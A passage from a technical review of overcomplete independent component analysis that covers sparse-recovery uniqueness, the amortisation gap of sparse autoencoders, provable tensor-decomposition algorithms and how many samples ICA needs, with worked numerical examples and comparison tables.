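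For real-valued data, a model is separable exactly when A has full column rank and at most one source is Gaussian. If a matrix W recovers the sources, then WA has a single non-zero entry in each row and column, so its rank is k. The rank of WA cannot exceed the rank of A, which is at most d, so k ≤ d. Overcomplete models have k > d, so none of them is separable, however non-Gaussian the sources are. This only rules out recovery by a linear W, and a nonlinear function of x can do better when the sources are sparse.

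### Many sets of sources fit the same measurements

When k > d, some non-zero vectors v satisfy Av = 0. They form the *null space* of A, which has at least k − d dimensions. If s fits the measurements, so does s + v, because A(s + v) = As.

Take the mixing directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) again, now with three non-Gaussian sources, so that A is identifiable. Since a₃ = a₁ + a₂, the null space is the line through (−1, −1, 1). For x = (1, 1), the solutions are

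s = (1 − t, 1 − t, t)

for any number t. A common way to choose among them is to minimise the sum of absolute values, here 2|1 − t| + |t|. The minimum is 1, at t = 1, which gives (0, 0, 1).

For x = (2, 1), the solutions are (2 − t, 1 − t, t), and the same rule gives (1, 0, 1), whose sum is 2. If the true sources are (2, 1, 0), whose sum is 3, the rule gets all three wrong. In general, the rule sets t to the median of x₁, x₂ and 0. When only sources 1 and 2 are active, it therefore recovers the sources if they have opposite signs and fails if they have the same sign.

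The choice also depends on the scale of the sources, which ICA does not determine. If we divide a₃ by 3 and multiply s₃ by 3, the model is the same, but explaining x = (1, 1) with source 3 alone now gives a sum of absolute values of 3. The rule then selects sources 1 and 2, for which the sum is 2. Researchers usually fix the scale by giving every column length 1, but this is a convention.

### When the sparsest solution is unique

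Knowing that few sources are active at once may be enough to recover them, depending on the *spark* of A, the smallest number of columns that are linearly dependent. When k > d, the spark is the Kruskal rank plus one.

A non-zero vector in the null space of A gives a linear relation among the columns of A, so it has at least spark(A) non-zero entries. The difference between two distinct solutions is such a vector, so their numbers of active sources must add up to at least spark(A). Therefore, if a solution has fewer than spark(A)/2 active sources, every other solution has more. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) traces this uniqueness theorem to work by Gorodnitsky and Rao and by Donoho and Elad.

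In the example, any two columns are linearly independent but all three are not, so the spark is 3 and the theorem applies only when one source is active. It guarantees that (0, 0, 1) is the unique sparsest solution for x = (1, 1). For x = (2, 1), there are three sparsest solutions, (2, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, −1, 2).

The sparsest solution need not be the true one. The sources (1, 1, 0) also give x = (1, 1). If strengths vary continuously, two active sources almost never have exactly equal strengths. But if "cat" and "car" are features that are either off or on at strength 1, an input with both gives the same x as an input with only a third feature along cat+car.

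The spark is at most d + 1, and generic matrices reach this limit. With 768 measurements, the theorem then covers up to 384 active sources, however many sources there are in total. *Spark Level Sparsity and the ℓ₁ Tail Minimization* (2016) finds that randomly chosen strengths are ambiguous with probability zero as long as fewer than spark(A) − 1 sources are active, which raises the limit to 767 for typical inputs. But a single triple like cat, car and cat+car reduces the spark to 3. The guarantee for all inputs then covers only one active source, although this triple creates ambiguity only when at least two of its three features are active.

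Finding the sparsest solution is NP-hard in general (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025, *From superposition to sparse codes*), which is one reason to minimise the sum of absolute values instead. For suitable matrices, such as random ones, *compressed sensing* theory shows that m active sources can be recovered with high probability if d is larger than a constant times m log(k/m). With 36 active sources out of 16,896, m log(k/m) is about 220, which is well below 768, but whether 768 measurements are enough depends on the constant.

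Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, apply the spark condition to networks trained to classify. They assume that the labels depend on the features only through a linear compression, whose spark is more than twice the number of active features. If a layer has at least as many dimensions as the compression, and training reaches the global minimum of the loss, the part of the layer that affects the classification is linear in the features. This linear map has the same null space as the compression, and therefore the same spark, so sparse features are recoverable in principle. If the layer has fewer dimensions, the best encoding is generally nonlinear, and x = As no longer describes it.

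### What probability adds

If we know A and the distributions of the sources, Bayes' rule gives a probability distribution over s for each x, called the *posterior*. In the example, its density at t is proportional to

p₁(x₁ − t) p₂(x₂ − t) p₃(t),

where pⱼ is the density of source j. Suppose every source is Laplace with density ½exp(−|s|). The peak of the posterior, its *mode*, is then the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values.

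For x = (1, 1), the posterior mode is (0, 0, 1), but the posterior mean is about (0.29, 0.29, 0.71). The mean has the smallest expected squared error of any estimate, though it is not sparse. Each source still has a standard deviation of 0.59, compared with 1.41 before we saw x. For x = (2, 1), the mean and mode are both (1, 0, 1), and each source has a standard deviation of 0.72. The density at (2, 1, 0) is 37% of the density at the mode, so those could plausibly be the true sources.

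A Laplace source is never exactly zero, so consider a sparser model in which each source is off with probability 0.9 and otherwise follows the same Laplace distribution. Now x = (1, 1) implies s = (0, 0, 1) with probability 1, because any other explanation requires an exact coincidence. For x = (2, 1), the posterior is spread over several explanations:

| Active sources | s | Probability |
|---|---|---|
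| 1 and 3 | (1, 0, 1) | 55% |
| 1 and 2 | (2, 1, 0) | 20% |
| 2 and 3 | (0, −1, 2) | 20% |
| All three | (2 − t, 1 − t, t) for some other t | 5% |

The best guess is wrong 45% of the time, even though we know A and the source distributions exactly and there is no noise.

### When the data determine the source distributions

The posterior depends on the source distributions, which an analyst would also have to learn from x. This is possible in principle if the model is unique.

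Eriksson and Koivunen proved that an overcomplete model with no parallel columns is unique under two conditions. The characteristic functions of the sources must be analytic or never zero, and none of them may contain a factor exp(q(t)), where q is a polynomial of degree two or more. A Gaussian part gives such a factor, with degree two. As in the Kagan–Linnik–Rao proof, the logarithms of the characteristic functions of matching sources can differ only by a polynomial. The second condition limits this polynomial to degree one, which corresponds to a shift of the source.

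Sources with Gaussian parts can also have unique distributions if the mixing directions are suitable. The polynomial differences along the mixing directions must sum to zero, since both descriptions give the same x. If the matrices a₁a₁ᵀ, …, aₖaₖᵀ are linearly independent, the quadratic terms can cancel only if they are all zero. The same is true of higher powers, because a linear relation among those would imply one among the squares. So no Gaussian part can move from one source to another.

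The directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) satisfy this condition. With three Laplace sources, the distribution of x therefore determines A, the source distributions and the posterior, but not s. Generic directions satisfy the condition for up to k = d(d + 1)/2 sources, which is 295,296 for 768 measurements.

With two measurements and four sources, the four matrices are always linearly dependent. In the earlier example of this size, where Gaussian noise could move between sources, the first source's variance is larger by 2 in one description than in the other. The two descriptions give different posteriors for the sources given the same x, and we cannot determine which to use from any amount of data.

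### Why a one-layer encoder falls short

Minimising a sum of absolute values means solving an optimisation problem for every x. A standard SAE replaces this with one fixed formula,

ŝ = ReLU(Wx + b),

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The difference in quality between the sparse codes from such an encoder and the best possible ones is called the *amortisation gap*.

The three-source example shows what the formula cannot do. When x₁ and x₂ are positive, the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values is

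(x₁ − m, x₂ − m, m), where m is the smaller of x₁ and x₂.

A one-layer encoder can compute the first two entries, which are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). It cannot compute the third entry, m, which should be 1 at x = (2, 1) and at x = (1, 2), and 1.5 halfway between them. The ReLU of a linear function is never higher at a midpoint than the average of its values at the two ends, which here is 1. One extra layer is enough to compute m, because m = x₂ − ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

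O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that if k > d and any two sources can be active together, no one-layer encoder recovers every sparse s exactly, even when compressed sensing could. The proof is short if we leave out b. Let C = WA, so that the encoder computes ReLU(Cs). With only source i active at strength 1, entry i of the output must be 1, so Cᵢᵢ = 1. With sources i and j both active at strength 1, entry i must still be 1, so Cᵢⱼ = 0. C must therefore be the identity matrix, which has rank k, but WA has rank at most d < k.

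This is a worst-case result about exact values. O'Neill and colleagues cite earlier proofs that one-layer encoders can find the active sources with high probability if the sources are random and the weights start close to the true dictionary. If we know which sources are active and their columns are linearly independent, we can find their exact strengths by solving linear equations. The limit on rank also doesn't apply to encoders that use several rounds of computation.

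To measure the gap, O'Neill and colleagues generated data with 16 sources, 8 measurements and 3 active sources at a time. Generic directions in this setting have spark 9, so the true sources are the unique sparsest solution. They scored recovery by pairing each true source with a learned one and averaging the absolute correlations, so a perfect score is 1.

- When they trained encoders directly on the true sources, the best encoder with a hidden layer scored about 0.1 higher than the SAE encoder. The gap was slightly larger with 1,000 sources, 200 measurements and 20 active sources.
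- When they supplied the true dictionary, encoders with a hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than the SAE. Optimising the code separately for each x did best.
- When the methods had to learn both the dictionary and the sources, sparse coding, which optimises every code, scored over 10% higher than the others. The encoders with a hidden layer were only slightly better than the SAE.

Scores in the last test ranged from 0.7 to 0.8, so even the better methods were far from recovering the sources perfectly. The scores fell to 0.5–0.6 when some sources were active much more often than others. The sources in these tests could be negative. If the encoders ended in a ReLU, as in the proof, they could not output negative values, which may explain part of sparse coding's advantage.

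O'Neill and colleagues also trained three methods on activations from the ninth layer of GPT-2 Small, each with a dictionary of 16,896 directions. The true features are unknown, so they tested interpretability instead. GPT-4o wrote an explanation of each feature, and a second copy used that explanation to predict which examples would activate the feature. The median F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.83 for the method with a hidden layer in its encoder and about 0.6 for the standard SAE.

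Closing the amortisation gap may not have caused the improvement, because the methods also learned different dictionaries. The method that optimised each code separately scored only about 0.6, which O'Neill and colleagues attribute to poor training. A feature can also be easy to explain without being one of the true sources. Klindt and colleagues suggest that poor inference might be one reason SAEs do not always find the same features in different models.

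Even an encoder with no amortisation gap would return only one sparse code for each x, whereas the posterior can be spread over several. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) makes this distinction. For x = (2, 1), such an encoder could return (1, 0, 1) every time without indicating that this answer has a 45% chance of being wrong.

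## Which algorithms provably find an overcomplete mixing matrix?

Finding the CP decomposition of an arbitrary tensor is NP-hard, so every algorithm with a guarantee assumes something about the mixing directions. As Kothari, Moitra and Wein (2024) explain in *Overcomplete Tensor Decomposition via Koszul-Young Flattenings*, some guarantees cover generic directions, while others cover only random ones. Randomness is a much stronger assumption because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular.

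### Power iteration in the complete case

When k = d, whitening makes the mixing directions perpendicular. If every source has variance 1, the whitened directions v₁, …, vₖ have length 1, and the fourth-order cumulant tensor is

T = κ₁v₁^⊗4 + … + κₖvₖ^⊗4,

where κⱼ is the excess kurtosis of source j. *Tensor power iteration* starts from a random unit vector u and multiplies T by u along three of its four indices. This gives the vector

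T(u) = κ₁(v₁ᵀu)³v₁ + … + κₖ(vₖᵀu)³vₖ.

The algorithm rescales this vector to length 1 and repeats the step.

Suppose there are two sources with weights κ₁ = 2 and κ₂ = 1, and let ρ be the ratio of v₁ᵀu to v₂ᵀu. Each step changes ρ to 2ρ³. Starting from 0.75, the ratio goes

0.75, 0.84, 1.20, 3.47, 83.

The starting vector is closer to v₂, but after four steps u is within 0.7 degrees of v₁, and one more step takes the ratio above a million. Each step cubes √2ρ, so a positive ρ grows if it starts above 1/√2 (about 0.71) and shrinks towards zero if it starts below, in which case u converges to v₂. With more sources, u converges to the vⱼ with the largest starting value of √|κⱼ| |vⱼᵀu|. Subtracting that source's term from T and starting again gives the next source.

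The algorithm can estimate T(u) directly from the samples without storing T, because T(u) equals E[(uᵀz)³z] − 3u for whitened data z. The kurtosis version of FastICA uses the same expression as its update.

### Power iteration with more sources than measurements

Whitening can make at most d directions perpendicular, a limit that Albera, Ferréol and colleagues (2004) discuss in *Blind Identification of Overcomplete MixturEs of sources (BIOME)*. Power iteration can still run when k > d, but it generally no longer converges to the mixing directions.

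For example, consider a mixture of four sources in three measurements, where the columns of the mixing matrix are the three coordinate axes and (1, 1, 1)/√3. All the sources have variance 1 and the same positive kurtosis. Kruskal's condition holds, so the fourth-order tensor has only one decomposition. If we whiten the data and start power iteration exactly at the direction of the first axis, the terms for the other sources shift the estimate, and it converges about 1.5 degrees from the correct direction, even with exact cumulants. Subtracting the wrong term then introduces errors into the search for the remaining sources.

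There are two main ways around this problem. One is to replace each aⱼ with the matrix aⱼaⱼᵀ, since up to d(d + 1)/2 symmetric d × d matrices can be linearly independent, compared with only d vectors. The other is to assume that the directions are close enough to perpendicular for the pull to be small.

### FOOBI

De Lathauwer, Castaing and Cardoso (2007), in *Fourth-Order Cumulant-Based Blind Identification of Underdetermined Mixtures*, take the first approach. Their algorithm, FOOBI (fourth-order-only blind identification), develops an idea that Cardoso published in 1991. It requires every source to have non-zero kurtosis and the matrices aⱼaⱼᵀ to be linearly independent. Let W be the set of all linear combinations of these matrices. FOOBI first finds W and then looks for the matrices of rank one in it:

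1. Write the cumulant tensor as a matrix with a row and a column for each pair of measurements. Its rank is k. Reshape its k eigenvectors with non-zero eigenvalues into d-by-d matrices, and scale each by the square root of the size of its eigenvalue. The results, H₁ to Hₖ, are a basis of W.
2. Look for combinations X = b₁H₁ + … + bₖHₖ of rank one. A non-zero matrix has rank one exactly when all its 2-by-2 determinants are zero, which gives quadratic equations in the numbers b₁ to bₖ.
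3. Replace each product bₛbₜ with a separate unknown mₛₜ, which makes the equations linear. Solve them for the k-by-k symmetric matrices with entries mₛₜ.
4. Find the eigenvectors that all these solutions have in common. Each one contains the coefficients b of one matrix aⱼaⱼᵀ, which gives aⱼ.

Suppose a₁ and a₂ are the two axes of a plane, and the first step returns, apart from scale, H₁ = a₁a₁ᵀ + a₂a₂ᵀ and H₂ = a₁a₁ᵀ − a₂a₂ᵀ. Then X is diagonal with entries b₁ + b₂ and b₁ − b₂, so it has rank one only if b₁² − b₂² = 0. The linear version of this equation is m₁₁ = m₂₂, which leaves m₁₂ free. All such matrices have the eigenvectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), which give X = 2a₁a₁ᵀ and X = 2a₂a₂ᵀ.

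The fourth step assumes that all the kurtoses have the same sign. If they do not, De Lathauwer and colleagues use a more general form of diagonalisation.

Replacing products with separate unknowns can introduce false solutions. To exclude them, there must be at least as many independent equations as pairs of sources, so

k(k − 1)/2 ≤ d²(d² − 1)/12.

This allows k up to about 0.41d², but for real-valued data De Lathauwer and colleagues only conjectured that a limit of this kind is enough for generic directions. *Computing linear sections of varieties* (Johnston, Lovitz and Vijayaraghavan, 2022) gives a counterexample to a lemma in an earlier analysis by De Lathauwer and proves a general theorem about finding solutions of polynomial equations within a linear space. The theorem, applied to symmetric matrices of rank one, guarantees success for generic directions up to k = d(d − 1)/6. With ten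 measurements, that is 15 sources, while the count of equations allows 41. The paper's algorithm also certifies that W contains no other matrices of rank one.

De Lathauwer and colleagues tested FOOBI on simulated radio signals with four antennas and five or six sources. FOOBI was more accurate than BIRTH, a sixth-order method by Albera and others, and about 40 times faster, because estimating cumulants took up most of BIRTH's running time. BIRTH did better when two mixing directions were very close, because the angle between similar vectors grows when they are raised to higher tensor powers. For two directions 10 degrees apart, the angle is 14 degrees between a₁^⊗2 and a₂^⊗2 and 17 degrees between a₁^⊗3 and a₂^⊗3.

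### Fourier PCA

Goyal, Vempala and Xiao (2013), in *Fourier PCA and Robust Tensor Decomposition*, gave the first polynomial-time algorithm for overcomplete ICA with a guarantee for finite samples. It uses the logarithm of the characteristic function, which for ICA data is a sum of one function ψⱼ(aⱼᵀt) per source. Its fourth derivatives at a point t form the tensor

ψ₁⁗(a₁ᵀt)a₁^⊗4 + … + ψₖ⁗(aₖᵀt)aₖ^⊗4.

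At t = 0 this is the fourth-order cumulant tensor. At other points the directions are the same but the weights differ. For a fair coin flip, for example, the weight is −2 when aⱼᵀt = 0 and about −4.9 when aⱼᵀt = 0.5.

The algorithm estimates this tensor at two random points and writes each tensor as a matrix, as FOOBI does. The two matrices are

M = VDVᵀ and M′ = VD′Vᵀ,

where column j of V lists the entries of aⱼaⱼᵀ, and the diagonal matrices D and D′ contain the weights. If V is invertible, then

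MM′⁻¹ = V(DD′⁻¹)V⁻¹,

so the columns of V are the eigenvectors of MM′⁻¹. (If V is not square, the algorithm first restricts both matrices to the space that its columns span.) The eigenvectors are unique if the k ratios of weights are all different, which is why the two points are random. Reshaping each eigenvector into a d-by-d matrix and finding the closest matrix of rank one gives aⱼ.

Gaussian noise, even with unknown covariance, contributes nothing to the fourth derivatives at any point, just as it adds nothing to the fourth-order cumulants.

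The main condition on A is again that the matrices aⱼaⱼᵀ are linearly independent, which generic directions satisfy for up to k = d(d + 1)/2 sources. No method can handle that many sources from W alone. With two measurements and three sources, for example, W contains every symmetric 2-by-2 matrix, so it gives no information about the directions. Fourier PCA can still find them, because the weights at a random point also depend on cumulants of order six and higher. Derivatives of a higher even order can handle even more sources, and for any A without parallel columns, some order is high enough.

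The sources must have finite moments up to a sufficient order, and each must have a non-zero cumulant above order four, though its kurtosis may be zero. By Marcinkiewicz's theorem, every non-Gaussian source with finite moments of all orders has such a cumulant. The guarantee weakens if this cumulant has a high order or if the matrices aⱼaⱼᵀ are close to linearly dependent. The running time and number of samples are polynomial in k, but the exponent grows with the cumulant's order. *Max vs Min* (2014) calls the polynomial-time algorithms of that period impractical even in moderately high dimension, including for square mixing matrices.

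### Alternating power updates for nearly perpendicular directions

*Learning Overcomplete Latent Variable Models through Tensor Methods* (Anandkumar, Ge and Janzamin, 2015) returns to power iteration. It assumes that the directions are *incoherent*, meaning nearly perpendicular to each other, and meet some further conditions that random directions satisfy with high probability. The algorithm can keep a separate vector for each index of the tensor and update these vectors in turn.

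To see why incoherence helps, suppose all the weights are equal and u has reached a₁. At order four, each other source j still contributes (aⱼᵀa₁)³aⱼ to the next step. For random directions, aⱼᵀa₁ has size about 1/√d, and its cube is much smaller. The contributions also point in different directions and partly cancel. With 768 dimensions and 7,680 random directions, the component of their sum perpendicular to a₁ has size about 0.016, compared with 1 for the term from a₁ itself. At order three, where the inner product is squared instead of cubed, it is about 0.2. The full algorithm has a second stage that removes the remaining error.

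The guarantee depends on the starting vectors. If prior information gives a rough estimate of each direction, the method works for almost d^1.5 directions at order three and almost d² at order four. Without prior information, the method gets its starting vectors from random slices of the tensor. Anandkumar and colleagues prove that this works for k up to βd, for any constant β, but the number of starts grows like k to the power β². With twice as many sources as measurements (β = 2), that is k⁴, or more than 5 trillion starts at d = 768, ignoring constant factors. This is a worst-case bound, and fewer starts may be enough in practice.

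### A semidefinite programme

Podosinnikova, Perry and colleagues (2019), in *Overcomplete Independent Component Analysis via SDP*, look for matrices of rank one in W, like FOOBI, but find W without using fourth-order cumulants. They weight each sample x by exp(tᵀx) for some vector t and compute the covariance of the weighted data. For ICA data, this *generalised covariance* has the form

ω₁(t)a₁a₁ᵀ + … + ωₖ(t)aₖaₖᵀ,

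so it belongs to W. With more than k random choices of t, these matrices normally span all of W. The average of exp(tᵀx) must be finite, which excludes sources with very heavy tails. Gaussian noise adds its own covariance to every one of these matrices, so with strong noise one would need to use the differences between them.

The second step is to choose a random matrix G and find the matrix B in W that maximises the sum of the products GᵢⱼBᵢⱼ, subject to B having trace 1 and no negative eigenvalues. This is a *semidefinite programme*, so every local optimum is also global. If the mixing directions have length 1, the matrices aⱼaⱼᵀ are corners of the set of allowed matrices, and a unique maximum of a linear function always lies at a corner. But the set can have other corners, and the method may return one of those instead.

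Podosinnikova and colleagues proved that for random directions and exact W, the programme returns one of the aⱼaⱼᵀ with high probability if k is less than about 2d log d. They conjecture that the true limit is d²/4. In simulations with 10 to 50 measurements, also with exact W, the programme succeeded in every run below d²/4. An older conjecture gives the same threshold for a closely related problem, whether an ellipsoid can pass through k random points in d dimensions.

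Each run finds only one direction. To find the rest, the algorithm tries many choices of G, groups similar answers, and then searches again, excluding the directions it has already found. An error in one direction can therefore affect later ones, and the theorem does not cover this process.

In tests on samples with 15 measurements and 30 uniform sources, the semidefinite programme was slightly more accurate than FOOBI, and Fourier PCA had larger errors. Podosinnikova and colleagues also used the programme to find 150 directions in 6.76 million image patches of 49 pixels each. This took about two hours on a laptop, while FOOBI and Fourier PCA required too much computation to run on this problem. The true directions are unknown, so the experiment shows only that the method is fast enough for a problem of this size.

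### Methods from 2024 and 2025

Several newer results concern third-order tensors, which are much smaller than higher-order ones. At d = 768, a symmetric third-order tensor has about 76 million distinct entries. It contains no information about symmetric sources, but it can still reveal features that are usually zero and otherwise positive.

The classical method for order three is *simultaneous diagonalisation*. It multiplies the tensor by two random vectors to get two matrices with the same directions but different weights, then finds eigenvectors as Fourier PCA does. This works only for k ≤ d. Chen and Rademacher choose the two vectors to be nearly perpendicular to the extra directions, which nearly removes those directions from both matrices. They find these vectors by random search, which takes time exponential in the number of extra directions.

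According to *Tensor decomposition beyond uniqueness, with an application to the minrank problem* (2025), Pascal Koiran found the first efficient algorithm for generic overcomplete tensors of order three, which handles up to 4d/3 terms. Kothari and colleagues raised the limit to just under 2d, above Kruskal's limit of about 1.5d. They convert the tensor into a larger matrix in which every term has the same rank. The simplest version has 3d rows and gives each term rank 2, so it can detect at most 1.5d terms. A version with 126d rows gives each term rank 70 and reaches 1.8d. Getting closer to 2d requires even larger matrices, and Kothari and colleagues prove that no conversion of this type can exceed 2d.

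Their theorem does not directly apply to ICA because it assumes that the vectors for the three indices are generic and unrelated, whereas a cumulant tensor repeats the same vector three times. No one has yet analyzed how errors in the tensor affect the result.

For tensors of order four, Shi, Lindberg and Kileel (2025), in *Efficient Tensor Decomposition via Moment Matrix Extension*, treat the known tensor as part of a higher-order tensor with the same directions. Requiring both tensors to have the same rank gives equations for the missing entries. They prove that for generic symmetric tensors with up to 2d − 1 terms, these entries can be found by solving linear equations, and the directions then follow from eigenvectors. They conjecture that this works for a number of terms proportional to d², with a larger constant than existing methods achieve. Computer-assisted proofs confirm the conjecture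 for d from 3 to 18. For large d, the general proven bound of 2d − 1 is still well below the limit for FOOBI.

Kothari and colleagues cite evidence that efficient algorithms cannot decompose even random tensors of order r with many more than d^(r/2) terms. At order four this limit is about d², or 590,000 terms at d = 768, while the decomposition remains unique for up to about 19 million terms. If this limit holds, an efficient algorithm could find only a small fraction of the directions that a single fourth-order tensor can determine.

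The table compares the limits that these papers prove. The last column shows whether a proof also covers cumulants or derivatives estimated from samples.

| Method | Directions | Proved limit on k | At d = 768 | Sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power iteration | Linearly independent | d | 768 | Yes |
| FOOBI | Generic | d(d − 1)/6 | 98,176 | For some variants |
| Fourier PCA, fourth derivatives | Linearly independent aⱼaⱼᵀ | d(d + 1)/2 | 295,296 | Yes |
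| Alternating updates, good starts, order four | Random | Almost d² | Below 590,000 | Yes |
| Alternating updates, no prior information | Random | βd for any constant β | 768β | Yes |
| Semidefinite programme | Random | About 2d log d | About 10,200 | No |
| Larger matrices, order three | Generic, not symmetric | Just under 2d | Just under 1,536 | No |
| Moment matrix extension, order four | Generic | 2d − 1 | 1,535 | No |

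The limits for random directions and for the order-three method are asymptotic in d, so their values at d = 768 are only a guide. Wang and Seigal's algorithm for one Gaussian source can use any suitable fourth-order method for its first step.

### Memory and running time

For 768 measurements, the fourth-order cumulant tensor has roughly 15 billion distinct entries, which take up 117 gigabytes at eight bytes each. Storing the tensor as a full matrix with 768² rows and columns takes 2.8 terabytes. A sixth-order tensor would have about 290 trillion distinct entries.

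Podosinnikova and colleagues list how the computational requirements of three methods grow with problem size. In the table, n is the number of samples and s is the number of generalised covariances. The last column shows how many numbers each method must store for 768 measurements and 1,536 sources, with s = 2k and ignoring constant factors.

| Method | Time | Memory | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|---|
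| FOOBI | nd⁴ + k²d⁴ + k⁶ | d⁴k² + k⁴ | 8 × 10¹⁷ |
| Fourier PCA | nd⁴ | d⁴ | 3 × 10¹¹ |
| Semidefinite programme | nsd² | sd² | 2 × 10⁹ |

FOOBI is therefore infeasible at this size. Fourier PCA would need terabytes of memory, and each pass over a million samples would take more than 10¹⁷ operations. The semidefinite programme needs about 15 gigabytes, which an ordinary workstation can hold.

Power updates need even less memory, because one can compute them from the samples without whitening the data or building the tensor:

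T(u) = E[(uᵀx)³x] − 3E[(uᵀx)²]E[(uᵀx)x].

With a million samples, one update takes about 1.5 billion multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. But the guarantees for these updates require nearly perpendicular directions and either a good starting point for each direction or a very large number of starts.

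## How much data does ICA need, and how close to Gaussian may sources be?

An analyst with n samples knows the distribution of x only approximately. If two mixing matrices produce distributions that differ by less than the sampling error, the analyst cannot tell which matrix is correct.

### Nearly Gaussian sources

When data are close to Gaussian, an estimate of excess kurtosis from n samples has a standard error of about √(24/n), which is 0.05 for 10,000 samples. At that sample size, a direction with excess kurtosis 3 is easy to detect, but one with 0.03 can't be distinguished from a Gaussian direction. An excess kurtosis of 0.03 reaches two standard errors at about 107,000 samples, and halving the kurtosis quadruples the number of samples needed.

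Sokol and colleagues (2014), in *Quantifying identifiability in independent component analysis*, studied sources that become more Gaussian as the number of samples n grows. Each source is a *contaminated Gaussian*, which takes its value from a fixed non-Gaussian distribution with probability β and from a Gaussian otherwise. If both distributions have mean zero and variance 1, and the non-Gaussian one has excess kurtosis κ, the source has excess kurtosis βκ. If the non-Gaussian distribution is Laplace and β = 1/√n, the source's excess kurtosis is 3/√n and the standard error is 4.9/√n, so the excess kurtosis stays at 0.6 standard errors for every n.

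Their theorem compares the cumulative distribution functions of the data under two invertible matrices A and B with AAᵀ = BBᵀ, which would be indistinguishable if the sources were Gaussian. For small β, the largest gap between the two functions is at most proportional to β. The empirical distribution function of n samples differs from the true one by about 1/√n. If β shrinks faster than 1/√n, the samples are eventually as close to the distribution under B as to the one under A, so this comparison determines only AAᵀ. If β shrinks at exactly the rate 1/√n, the gap and the sampling error remain comparable. If β shrinks more slowly, A can be distinguished from B, under a further condition on the two matrices.

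Sokol and colleagues say only that their results "suggest" a limit on estimating A. They are right to be cautious, because other statistics can be more sensitive. For example, if the contamination is a coin flip between +1 and −1 and β = n^(−3/4), then among 100 million samples each source equals exactly +1 or −1 about 100 times. With two measurements and no noise, the samples where one source takes these values lie on two lines parallel to the other source's mixing direction, and a search for lines would find them.

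In a real dataset β is fixed, so the theorem is best read as a rule of thumb. With 100,000 samples, 1/√n is about 0.3%, and contamination well below that is hard to use.

### How the number of samples grows with dimension

*Large Dimensional Independent Component Analysis* (Auddy and Yuan, 2023) works out how many samples the complete case needs as d grows. It assumes the sources have finite moments up to slightly above order eight. It also assumes their excess kurtosis is neither close to zero nor very large, except that, as before, one source may have zero excess kurtosis.

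Let ε be the sine of the angle between a true direction and its estimate, after whitening. If each sample has d measurements, the best possible method needs about d/ε² samples. Roughly, this is because a direction has about d free coordinates, and with n samples each has an error of about 1/√n, so the total error is about √(d/n). For 768 measurements and ε = 0.1, an error of about 6 degrees, the method needs about 77,000 samples, up to a constant factor.

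The constant depends on the sources. For a practical algorithm with enough data, Auddy and Yuan give the standard error of an estimated direction along any perpendicular direction. For a symmetric source s with variance 1 and excess kurtosis κ, it is

√(E[s⁶]/n) / |κ|.

This error is about 3.2/√n for a Laplace source. For a nearly Gaussian source with excess kurtosis 0.1, the formula gives about 39/√n, so the same accuracy takes about 150 times as many samples.

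Maximising sample kurtosis does not achieve the d/ε² limit. Each whitened sample has length about √d. If a direction u points at one sample, that sample's projection onto u is about √d, so it adds about d²/n to the average fourth power. With d = 768 and n = 100,000, that sample adds 5.9 to the excess kurtosis, almost twice the value for a Laplace source, although u is nearly perpendicular to every mixing direction. Auddy and Yuan prove that when n is far below d², even the direction with the largest sample kurtosis is nearly perpendicular to every mixing direction.

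Their optimal method limits the influence of large values, but it must estimate the kurtosis in up to 9^d directions, which is about 7 × 10²³ for d = 25.

They derive a lower bound of about d² samples for efficient algorithms, or 590,000 at d = 768. The proof covers algorithms whose output is a polynomial in the data of degree at most about log d. This class includes power iteration, and in several related problems its limits match those of the best known efficient algorithms. The proof is therefore good evidence, but not proof, that the bound holds for efficient algorithms in general. The bound is also asymptotic. The theorem divides d² by the tenth power of log d, which is larger than d² at d = 768, so 590,000 indicates the scale of the problem rather than a proven minimum.

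### FastICA from a random start

FastICA starts from a random unit vector w and repeatedly computes

w̃ = E[G′(wᵀz)z] − E[G″(wᵀz)]w,

where z is the whitened data, E is the average over the samples and G is a contrast function. It then rescales w̃ to length 1. When w stops changing, the algorithm removes that direction from the data and starts again. Common choices of G are log cosh s and −exp(−s²/2). With G(s) = s⁴/4, the update is the power iteration described earlier.

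For exactly Gaussian data the two terms are equal, so the second term removes the part of the first that a Gaussian would produce. *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs* (Ricci, Bardone and Goldt, 2025) shows that, with unlimited data and large d, one full update finds a non-Gaussian direction almost exactly, while an update without the second term is hardly better than a random guess.

They then asked how FastICA performs with finite data. In their model, n samples in d dimensions are Gaussian in every direction except one, the planted direction, where each sample contains a random sign plus Gaussian noise. A random starting vector has an inner product of about 1/√d with the planted direction. The useful part of FastICA's update is proportional to the cube of this inner product, about d^(−3/2), while the sampling error has length about √(d/n). The useful part is larger than the sampling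 error only when n exceeds about d⁴.

Ricci and colleagues prove that FastICA's first step does not improve on the random start with d² samples, and that it finds the direction almost exactly with about d⁴. Their theorem covers only the first step, but in simulations further steps did not help at d² samples either. At d^3.2 samples, FastICA found the direction, though more slowly and with large fluctuations, so it may need fewer than d⁴ samples if it runs for many steps.

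More random starts are not a practical solution in high dimensions. Auddy and Yuan calculate that the number of starts needed to get close to a mixing direction grows exponentially with d. They instead multiply an estimate of the fourth-order cumulant tensor by many random matrices, which gives

κ₁(a₁ᵀGa₁)a₁a₁ᵀ + … + κ_d(a_dᵀGa_d)a_da_dᵀ

for each random matrix G, plus sampling error. In some of these sums one term is much larger than the rest, and the leading singular vector is then a good starting point for FastICA. With the ordinary sample moments this takes about d³ samples. Their improved estimate of the tensor reduces this to d², after which FastICA reaches the optimal error of about √(d/n).

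Ricci and colleagues propose a different remedy, based on *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), which updates w after each sample. Plain SGD needs about d³ samples in their model. When G measures kurtosis, they reduce this to about d² by averaging the contrast function over directions far from the current w, which strengthens the signal while the overlap is still small. With the two common choices of G, SGD still needs about d³ samples even with this averaging.

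The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. Its first two rows are for d sources and the others for one planted direction.

| Method | Samples | At d = 768 |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible, error of 6 degrees | 100d | 77,000 |
| Efficient algorithm with a good start | d² | 590,000 |
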